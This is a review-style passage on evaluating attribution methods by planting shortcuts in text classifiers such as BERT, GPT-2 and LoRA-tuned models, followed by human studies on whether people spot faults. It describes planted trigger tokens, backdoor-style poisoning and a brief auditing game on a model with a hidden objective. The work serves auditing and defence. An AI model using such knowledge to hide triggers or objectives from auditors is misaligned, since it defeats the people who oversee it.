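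Researchers usually cannot check the attributions in these experiments, because nobody knows which words the model used. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge this, and limited their analysis of errors to the synonyms for that reason. Comparing the attack with one that tries words in random order helps, because only the additional successes can count in favour of the scores. For BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, random order succeeded on 53.9% of texts and ranking by deletion on 54.3%. Looking only at the second figure would mean crediting the ranking with hundreds of successes that the search could have achieved without it.

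## Planted-shortcut experiments: do attributions point to a known fault?

Planted shortcuts let researchers check attribution scores directly, instead of judging them by the success of an attack. Other checks need stronger assumptions. Some researchers compare the scores with the words that people mark as evidence, but a model may not use the words a person would. Others mask the top-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes, which has the problems that Crothers and colleagues described. Bastings and colleagues note that such checks have led to conflicting advice about which attribution method to use. Training a model on purely artificial data makes the right explanation certain, but the findings may not hold for real text. Bastings and colleagues compromised by mixing artificial examples into real datasets. Sarpong and Commey value this design because it gives a controlled ground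 truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot provide.

### The protocol

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and the tokens that will carry it.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the shortcut, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and a second model of the same design on the original data.
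4. Run both models on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
5. Score the words of those test texts with each attribution method, and see how high the shortcut tokens rank.

Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut:

- Single token: the made-up token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have those meanings only if a third made-up token is also in the text.
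- Ordered pair: the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and the one that comes first gives the label.

The last two imitate the numerical ratings in many film reviews. It is hard to tell the verdict from a "3" alone, but "3 out of 10" makes it clear. For these types, the researchers also put single shortcut tokens into some of the ordinary training texts without changing the labels. Otherwise the model could have treated any text with an odd token as a special case.

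They planted each shortcut in three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences average about 20 tokens; IMDB, whose film reviews are about ten times longer; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. For each combination of shortcut and dataset, they trained a BERT model with 109 million parameters and an LSTM with about 5 million.

Step 4 checks that a model trained on the enlarged data gets nearly every shortcut text right, and that a model trained on the original data does no better than chance. All the models passed, with accuracy of at least 99.7% when the training data included the shortcut and 50% when it didn't. The first result shows that the model learned a rule that predicts these labels, and the second shows that ordinary words don't predict them.

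The planted shortcuts lowered accuracy on the ordinary test sets by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less, so a developer who looked only at those results would not have noticed the fault.

A word like "excellent" could deserve a higher score than "#1" in some texts, because the models also learned to read reviews. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers repeated the experiment with texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, so its tokens had to outweigh everything else, and got very similar results.

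### Precision at k and mean rank

The first measure, precision at k, applies to a shortcut of k tokens. It is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over a set D of test texts:

precision at k = (1/|D|) × Σ |top k tokens ∩ shortcut tokens| / k

Here k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the other two. The second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list of scores one has to go to find all the shortcut tokens, again averaged over the texts. The best possible mean rank is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others.

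Suppose the shortcut is the ordered pair of tokens "#0" and "#1", and an attribution method ranks the tokens of a review as "#1", "dull", "plot", "the", "#0", and so on. Precision is 0.5 because one of the top two tokens belongs to the shortcut. The rank is 5 because the second shortcut token appears in fifth place. A method that always ranks one shortcut token first and the other below second place also has a precision of 0.5, and its mean rank is the average position of the other token. Ranking the tokens at random gave a precision between 0 and 0.1.

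### The best method depends on the model

The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets. The "two tokens" columns combine the token in context and the ordered pair:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
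| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was close to perfect. Its lowest score was 0.87, for the token in context in the long IMDB reviews, and its mean rank there was still 2. Gradient times input uses the same gradients but did far worse. It ranked the single planted token first in only 29% of the short SST-2 sentences. For the token in context on IMDB, its mean rank was 214, so at least one of the two tokens was often near the bottom of the list.

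For the LSTMs, this order was nearly reversed. Gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts, while the gradient norm found only 37% of those in the Wikipedia comments and typically only one token of each two-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

Methods that found an easy shortcut did not always find a slightly harder one. For the LSTM on IMDB, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut changed from a single token to a token in context. With BERT, LIME found the single token in almost every text, but for the token in context on IMDB, its precision was 0.77 and its mean rank was 97. In many reviews, a developer reading LIME's highlights from the top would therefore have seen only half of the shortcut.

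Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's output. Other researchers had passed over it because it has no sign. The gradient norm usually helped very little in the attack experiments by Yoo and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. A planted token stands out because it decides the label by itself. In an ordinary review, several words share the influence, and an attacker also needs a replacement that works.

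### Settings that change the answer

The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, the method did no better on BERT than gradient times input, even with 1,000 steps. Switching to BERT's mask token, a placeholder for hidden words, improved precision in seven of the nine experiments and left it unchanged in the other two. For the single-token shortcut in SST-2, precision rose from 0.29 to 0.71. A baseline of padding tokens, which fill unused space after a short text, gave 0.79 on that test but only 0.14 for the ordered-pair shortcut in the same dataset.

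With the mask baseline, attributing the probability instead of the logit lowered precision for BERT in all nine experiments, for example from 0.71 to 0.48 for the single token in SST-2. This choice hardly affected the other gradient methods. For LIME on BERT, an "unknown word" token was usually a better placeholder than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because their fine-tuning included the unknown-word token but never the mask token.

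Knowing only that an audit of a BERT model used integrated gradients therefore gives a reader little basis for judging how far to trust it. Depending on the baseline and the choice of output, the method can find a decisive token or miss it most of the time. A developer can use the protocol to choose these settings in advance, by planting a shortcut in a copy of the training data, seeing which configuration finds it, and applying that configuration to the real model.

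### Why an earlier experiment found only 12% to 13%

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) reported a much worse result for BERT. In 30% of the training examples from a film-review dataset, they added "dragon" to the positive reviews and "lizard" to the negative ones. The planted word had the highest score in only 12.1% of cases with gradients and 13.5% with integrated gradients.

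Bastings and colleagues blame the way the experiment combined each token's slopes into one score. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the slopes so that scores could be positive or negative, but positive and negative slopes cancel in an average. For example, a token with slopes of 3, −3, 1 and −1 has an average of 0, even though small changes to its embedding could change the output a lot. Slopes don't cancel in the L2 norm, which is about 4.5 for this token.

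When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradients in their own experiments, precision for BERT fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. So averaging is a poor choice, but 0.4 is still more than three times the earlier figure.

The rest of the gap may come from how the two teams planted their shortcuts. "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so the model could classify them from their ordinary words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not report a test of whether the model relied on the planted words. If it often did not rely on them, a low score for "dragon" would be correct. The planted words had at least some effect on the model, since a method in the same paper that combines word scores with training examples found them up to 99% of the time. Bastings and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making the shortcut determine the label and then checking that the model had learned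 it.

### Actors' names in film reviews

A token such as "#0" in a sixth of the training texts is a much stronger signal than most natural shortcuts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more realistic shortcut. They used software to find actors' names in IMDB reviews and replace them with the names of other actors of the same gender. In each training run, they put one actor's name only into positive reviews and another's only into negative ones. They picked the actors arbitrarily, and one pair was Morgan Freeman (positive) and Adam Sandler (negative).

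The researchers cut each review to two sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2 to label it as positive or negative. There were 24,862 training reviews. In the main experiment, each planted name appeared in about 72 of them, or 0.3%. (The paper once prints this as 0.03%.) They then tested the model on roughly 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name. The table shows accuracy, averaged over four pairs of actors:

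| Test reviews | With the name planted in positive reviews | With the original name | With the name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones, an average of 33. In negative reviews, the drop ranged from 24 to 51 points across the four names from positive training reviews.

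The effect grew quickly with the names' frequency. When each name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified more than 92% of the negative reviews that contained the "positive" name. At 0.1%, or 24 reviews, two of the four names still lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and the other two lowered it by less than one.

The weakness also appeared when the correlation was imperfect. At the 0.1% frequency, the researchers put 20% of each name's reviews in the opposite class, and contradictory names still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A couple of dozen examples can therefore be enough to create a measurable weakness, even when some contradict the correlation. The GPT-2 classifier got only 77% of the unaltered reviews right, and a more accurate classifier might depend less on names.

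### Tracing the name through the model

Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that made its verdict on a review depend on a planted name. These parts could include attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a random name, then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed the verdict.

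A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. Early layers attached information to the name, and these heads carried it to the final token, where the model produces its answer. On positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with a random name and 63.5% with the planted "negative" name. Copying only this route's activity from the planted-name run into the random-name run lowered accuracy to 72.1%, so the route accounted for more than half of the drop.

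The finding led to a new attribution method, head-based token attribution. The score of token i is

score(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) × LD(vₕ(i))

where the sum runs over the heads whose output strongly favours one label over the other. The parts are as follows:

- Aₕ(i) is the attention weight, the share of its attention that head h gives to token i when it updates the final token.
- vₕ(i) is what the head would copy from token i. It is the token's internal representation multiplied by the head's own weights.
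- LD(v) is the logit difference, the amount by which v would raise the logit of one label above that of the other.

Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to an actor's name, and the information there would shift the logit difference by 5. The head adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the name's score. If it gives 0.3 of its attention to "the", where the information would shift the difference by only 0.1, it adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to that word's score. A token therefore needs both attention and information about the label to score highly, so attention weights alone can mislead.

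To compare the method with LIME and integrated gradients, Eshuijs and colleagues used two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the planted "negative" name and one with a random name, and measured how well each method's scores separated the two. The new method and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It needs much less computation than LIME, since it takes one forward pass and no gradients, while LIME ran the model on at least 1,000 altered copies of each review.

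The comparison favours the new method in some ways. The researchers designed the method after studying how this model handled these names, and they left the gradient norm, which had done best on BERT, out of the comparison. They also compared names only with other names, so a name could pass the test without having the highest score in its review. The results are therefore a weaker guide than precision at 1 would be to what a developer would notice.

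In reviews without planted names, the new method gave high scores to some plausible words. In a review that ended "Rating: 4/10", it scored "10" highest by far, while the top word was "vampire" for LIME and "annoy" for integrated gradients. In a negative review that mentioned Tarantino, part of the director's name scored highest. That could be a natural shortcut, but nobody tested it by changing the name.

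Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the method can mislead because a model that has processed the whole sentence correctly may store its conclusion at the last token, which is often a full stop. The full stop would then get a high score even though it didn't influence the conclusion, and an auditor might wrongly report that the model depends on punctuation.

### Switching off the heads

If a few heads carry the shortcut, switching them off should weaken it. Eshuijs and colleagues tried this on the heads that their method had selected:

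| Test reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, "negative" name | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, "positive" name | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average accuracy loss from a contradictory name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. Nearly all the remaining loss was in negative reviews with a "positive" name, where accuracy was still 11 points lower than with the original name.

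This is better evidence than the separation of scores, because it shows that the selected heads affected the model's answers. Switching off a different set of late heads would have shown how specific the repair was, but the researchers report no such control. They also caution that other heads can take over the function of those switched off, so the same repair might fail in a more complicated case.

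### Larger models

Models much larger than BERT and GPT-2 also learn planted shortcuts. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 22 million to 24 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The planted tokens were dates, country names or HTML tags.

In one experiment, the researchers put a single date into every training example of one class. They then put such a date into all 25,000 test reviews, whatever their true class. The model assigned 24,686 of the reviews to the class that had dates in training. A model trained without the dates assigned 14,003 to that class.

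Other experiments compared accuracy on clean test data with accuracy on data that had the planted tokens in their usual class. With dates making up 10% of the tokens in half of one class's reviews, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was 12.3 points more accurate when the dates were present. Llama-3-8B improved by less than 1 point on the same film reviews, but it may still have used the dates. They agreed with the true label, so a model that already classified nearly every review correctly had little room to improve.

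These experiments measured how much models relied on the planted tokens, not whether attribution methods could find them. Mateos Salles and colleagues looked at attention weights, which were more concentrated in reviews with planted tokens, but they showed this only for their smallest model.

Attribution tests on larger models have used other designs. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), whose experiments include Llama-3.1-70B, used inputs written to include distracting text. Gradient-based and attention-based methods failed to isolate the tokens that mattered, and the paper's own method did best. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted faults in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, but scored training examples instead of words. None of these experiments repeats the BERT protocol on a recent text generator, so they cannot show whether the gradient norm would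 still come first, and the reversal between BERT and the LSTMs is a good reason not to assume it would.

### Natural faults are harder to find and to score

The researchers in these experiments knew which tokens to look for, but developers usually do not. So other teams have planted faults in image classifiers and asked users to search for them.

Every test text contained a planted shortcut, so precision at k measured how often a method found a real fault, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) instead uses datasets with random labels. One consists entirely of full stops and commas in random order. Neither mark can help to predict a label, so if a method consistently gives one of them higher scores across many training runs, the difference probably comes from the method or the model's design. An auditor who finds that commas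 score highly would need such a comparison before calling them a shortcut.

The faults in the BERT experiments were also unusually strong, since the planted rule held without exception and nothing else in the text predicted the label. A natural shortcut often decides only some of the answers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied one such shortcut, numerical ratings, in 100 film reviews that contained them. Replacing each rating with 10 minus its value reversed BERT's verdict in 34% of the reviews, and deleting the rating reversed it in 9%. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five tokens with the highest attributions in 64% of the reviews with averaged gradients and in 78% with integrated gradients. It's hard to say whether 78% is too low or too high, because nobody knows how much the rating should have counted in each review. A planted shortcut avoids this problem because it is much simpler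 than most natural ones.

Rare shortcuts may also be harder to find with a method that relies on a few strongly affected heads. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted names less often, more components helped process them, and the most important head no longer distinguished a planted name from a random one.

Some shortcuts do not correspond to particular words. For example, a model may predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that an attribution method could then highlight every word in both sentences without revealing the rule. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients gave high scores to a planted trigger word, but when the trigger was the length of the text, the high scores were spread around the point where the text reached the trigger length. Bastings and colleagues limited their study to shortcuts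 made of words for this reason, and doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

Planted shortcuts also test only for words that matter too much, but the failures in the audits often involved words that mattered too little. Early evidence suggests that words that matter too little are harder to find. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applied attribution to internal features of GPT-2, using pairs of texts that differed by a known insertion or deletion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 for locating inserted sentiment and 0.52 for locating deleted sentiment.

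## Human studies: can people find a fault they have not been told about?

Several teams have tested how well people can find faults in a model using only the model and some attributions, without knowing whether anything is wrong. Early results were encouraging, but later, better-controlled studies had less encouraging results.

### Three successes with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people when they introduced LIME. Two used the newsgroup classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting". The researchers made a second version after removing many of these words by hand, and tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity:

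| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who compared only the newsgroup results would have picked the worse classifier. The researchers asked crowd workers which version would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw up to six posts, with up to six influential words per post for each classifier. With LIME, 89% chose the cleaned version.

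That result also depended on which posts people saw. The software added up each word's scores across all the posts, then picked posts that together covered as many of the important words as possible. People did much worse when the posts were chosen at random. Each condition had 100 people, but none judged the classifiers without an explanation. The comparison group saw words chosen by a simpler deletion method, and most also picked the right classifier.

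In the second experiment, crowd workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of a person's time in total, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers did not know about. However, the workers knew that their job was to find words the classifier should ignore, so they had no reason to trust it.

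The third experiment used a classifier that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing which parts of the pictures LIME highlighted:

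| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but nearly half the students had suspected the background without any help, and the two mistakes were strong clues. No group looked at the pictures twice without highlights, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

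*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study that used similar pictures of huskies and wolves and added the missing controls. The study compared people who saw explanations with people who saw none and people who saw an uninformative heat map. The uninformative map made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, so highlighting alone doesn't seem to help, and a poor attribution can do harm.

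### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether attributions still work when the user does not know what to look for. They used only images: hand X-rays labelled by bone maturity, knee X-rays labelled by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

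The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The first two were easy to see. They then added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the planted signal, they counted the model as faulty. They counted a model as sound only if fewer than 10% moved, for every signal and class.

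The researchers compared attribution maps by structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used three main measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a faulty model's map, for an image containing the signal, with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
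- The unknown-signal measure compares the maps of a faulty and a sound model for images without the signal. A high score is bad, because someone who sees only ordinary images gets no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a sound and a faulty model for images with the signal. A high score is bad, because the user may reject a sound model.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values on the backward pass.

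| Measure and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown signal, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

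All four methods could confirm that a model relied on the tag if the user tested an image with a tag, but none could confirm that a model relied on the blur.

False alarms are just as serious. In a variant of the third measure, Adebayo and colleagues compared a sound model's map with the ideal map for a faulty one. On dog photographs with a tag, integrated gradients scored 0.77 for sound models and 0.79 for faulty ones. The method highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the model relied on it, so the highlight was almost no evidence of a fault.

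Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the methods fail when the signal is unknown, but their numbers support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the unknown-signal scores for the tag were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the faulty models' maps did differ from those of sound models. That difference alone would not show an auditor that a model is faulty, because two sound models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps, and an auditor seldom has a sound version of the model to compare with.

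### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the problem to 200 people, including 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals.

Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested two methods that do not score parts of the input. Concept activation measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The table shows the median ratings:

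| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led people to clearly reject the faulty model unless they had been told about the fault, and even then only concept activation did. People using SmoothGrad gave the model a median rating of 3 whether or not they had been told, so they had doubts but did not reject it.

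"Ineffective" is a little too strong for the SmoothGrad result, however. Among people who had not been told about possible signals, those without explanations gave both models a 4. Those with SmoothGrad gave the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, which was significantly lower than the rating from the group without explanations. That difference could be enough to prompt further tests, though not to decide about deployment.

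*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier user study that also used images, found similar uncertainty. Most participants said the attribution had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but their recommendations for a model with a spurious background varied widely.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

A reply came the same year from Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human user with a program and asked whether it could tell a faulty model from a sound one by looking at an explanation. Their procedure has four steps:

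1. Plant a signal in one class, and train 100 faulty models on the altered data and 100 sound models on clean data.
2. Produce explanations with 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to say whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound model.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, using new images.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means that it found no usable information. Cardozo and colleagues used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise. The table shows the scores for integrated gradients. "Unaffected images" have no planted signal and belong to classes that never had one in training:

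| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The maps therefore contained information about the fault even for images without the signal. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3dshapes maps that would have alerted a person to it.

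They also criticised the similarity measures. In a test with artificial heat maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of an ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images have a similarity of almost zero, so the scale evidently depends on the images and the noise. A score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without a baseline for the same dataset.

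Still, this answers only part of the original result. The classifier learned from maps of 140 models, labelled as faulty or sound. The faulty models all had the same kind of fault as those in the test, so the fault was unknown only in that nobody pointed out its location. An auditor has one model and no labelled collection to learn from, so training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would come closer to the auditor's problem. The study supports the claim that attributions contain evidence of hidden faults, but is compatible with the finding that people fail to notice that evidence.

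### Predicting a text classifier

Text might be easier than images, since people can read the highlighted words. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do, a skill that anyone planning an attack or an audit needs. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

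In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers balanced the model's right and wrong answers so that students could not succeed by giving the true label.

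On film reviews, students were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. On tabular records of people's jobs and incomes, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, a statistically significant gain. None of the other four methods, including one that combined several kinds of explanation, clearly helped across both tests on text. The margins of error are wide enough that the study could have missed a useful effect, but the difference between the two kinds of data is a reason not to assume that a method that works on tables will work on text.

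One review shows how a tester can go wrong. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, each with a score below 0.04, which suggested that no single word mattered much. The altered version replaced three of them with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the prediction changed to negative.

Students also could not tell which explanations were useful. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8 out of 7, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and increased their overreliance on the AI.

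### Repairing a text classifier

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) had more success by showing people a summary of the whole model. Its classifiers each had 30 internal features. For each feature, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the training phrases that activated it, and displayed them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers said which class, if any, the cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with the class that the feature supported, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the final layer.

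On the newsgroup task, this removed about 14 of the 30 features. The average F1 score on the web pages from the LIME study rose from 0.731 to 0.799, while the score on newsgroup posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828. The word clouds for atheism had included many people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, which even a non-expert can see are irrelevant.

Gender bias was harder to remove. The workers' choices reduced it in a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses, but increased it in one that detected abusive language. Many of the second classifier's features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers had left these features on. The researchers then asked one annotator to switch off every feature whose main phrases included gender words. This removed 18 features and reduced the bias on the original dataset, but lowered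 F1 by 4%.

The workers already had instructions not to count gender words as evidence for either class, but this general warning was not enough when a feature mixed relevant and irrelevant words. The method would also take far more effort on a larger model, since even the basic version of BERT has 768 features before its final layer.

### Why "Chicago"?

People can also see a fault where there is a sensible explanation for a word's influence. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied a simple linear classifier that detects fake reviews of Chicago hotels and uses the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. They showed eight people reviews with the influential words highlighted. All eight were confused. Some ignored the highlights, and others made up reasons that had nothing to do with the classifier.

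Writers of the fake reviews tended to give a hotel's full name, including the city. A classifier trained on Chicago reviews had an F1 score of 0.88 on Chicago hotels but only 0.70 on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Yet in the reviews from each of those cities, the city's own name was among the strongest signs of deception. A participant who called "Chicago" a shortcut would have been right that the word fails elsewhere, but its link to deception was part of a broader pattern and not a meaningless accident. That pattern may not hold for all fake reviews, because crowd workers wrote these for a research dataset.

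The researchers then had language models propose a pattern behind each word, and the eight participants found these descriptions easier to reason about. In a separate study of 220 people, those who saw the descriptions became better at spotting fake reviews unaided than those who saw only the words. Qu, Arguello and Wang had reported similar benefits from explaining puzzling words in a study of 300 people (*Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, 2024). For example, "problems" can indicate positive sentiment because people write "no problems".

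These studies used small classifiers. Anthropic ran a blind auditing game with a newer language model, which had been trained to have a hidden objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, so the game tested whether people could find an unknown fault. However, it did not compare how people performed with and without attributions, and a hidden objective is a different kind of fault from reliance on an irrelevant word.

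### What separates the successes from the failures

People succeeded most often when the fault was easy to recognise once highlighted, as with snow, header words and surnames, which obviously should not decide the answer. A blurred background is hard to see in a heat map, and "Chicago" is easy to see but hard to judge. Seeing a feature therefore helps only if the person knows enough about the task to tell whether it should matter.

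People also need to see inputs that contain the fault. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup training posts, so someone reading six random posts would have a 77% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.78⁶). In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, each planted actor's name appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Six random reviews would include a given name less than 2% of the time, and 100 reviews only 26% of the time. Choosing texts by their important words, as in the LIME study, helps with common faults but may miss rare ones, because a word that appears in few texts has a low total importance score.

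Prior suspicion probably matters too, though the direct evidence is weaker. In the LIME studies, the questions hinted at a fault by asking which classifier was worse or which words to remove. Redwood's contractors also knew what kind of failure they were looking for. Only Adebayo and colleagues randomly varied what people knew. Their hint lowered the faulty model's median rating with concept activation but not with SmoothGrad. A suspicion may be most useful when it is specific enough to test, like the rule that finally reduced the gender bias.

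Software may be able to supply some of these suspicions. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. The model writes each pattern as a true-or-false rule that a program can check on any text, so an auditor can easily collect inputs that contain even a rare pattern. The auditor can then test the classifier on those inputs without first noticing the pattern in a heat map.

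## Tests that separate overfitting from reliance on meaningful inputs

A high attribution score can come from overfitting, a shortcut or sensible reliance on a meaningful word, and the score alone does not show which. A tester can try to tell them apart by counting how often the word appears in the data, editing texts, collecting new data or retraining the model. But the tester must also decide which words the model should use, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

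### Which correlations are spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the strictest answer in *Competency Problems*, where they argue that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a task that requires understanding language. With two labels, the probability of each label given any one word should be 0.5. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in sarcasm or after a negation. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful for sorting reviews accurately, but they object to it in tests of understanding, where a model could do well without working out how the words combine.

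They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose people draw examples from a balanced source, but whenever a certain word appears with a negative label, they reject the example with probability r and draw again. Among the examples they keep, the share of positive labels for that word is

1/(2 − r)

With no rejection the share is 0.5, and with r = 0.5 it is 0.67. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way does not remove the correlation.

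In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that some correlations are much more worrying than others. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" keeps the sentiment positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. We can also easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

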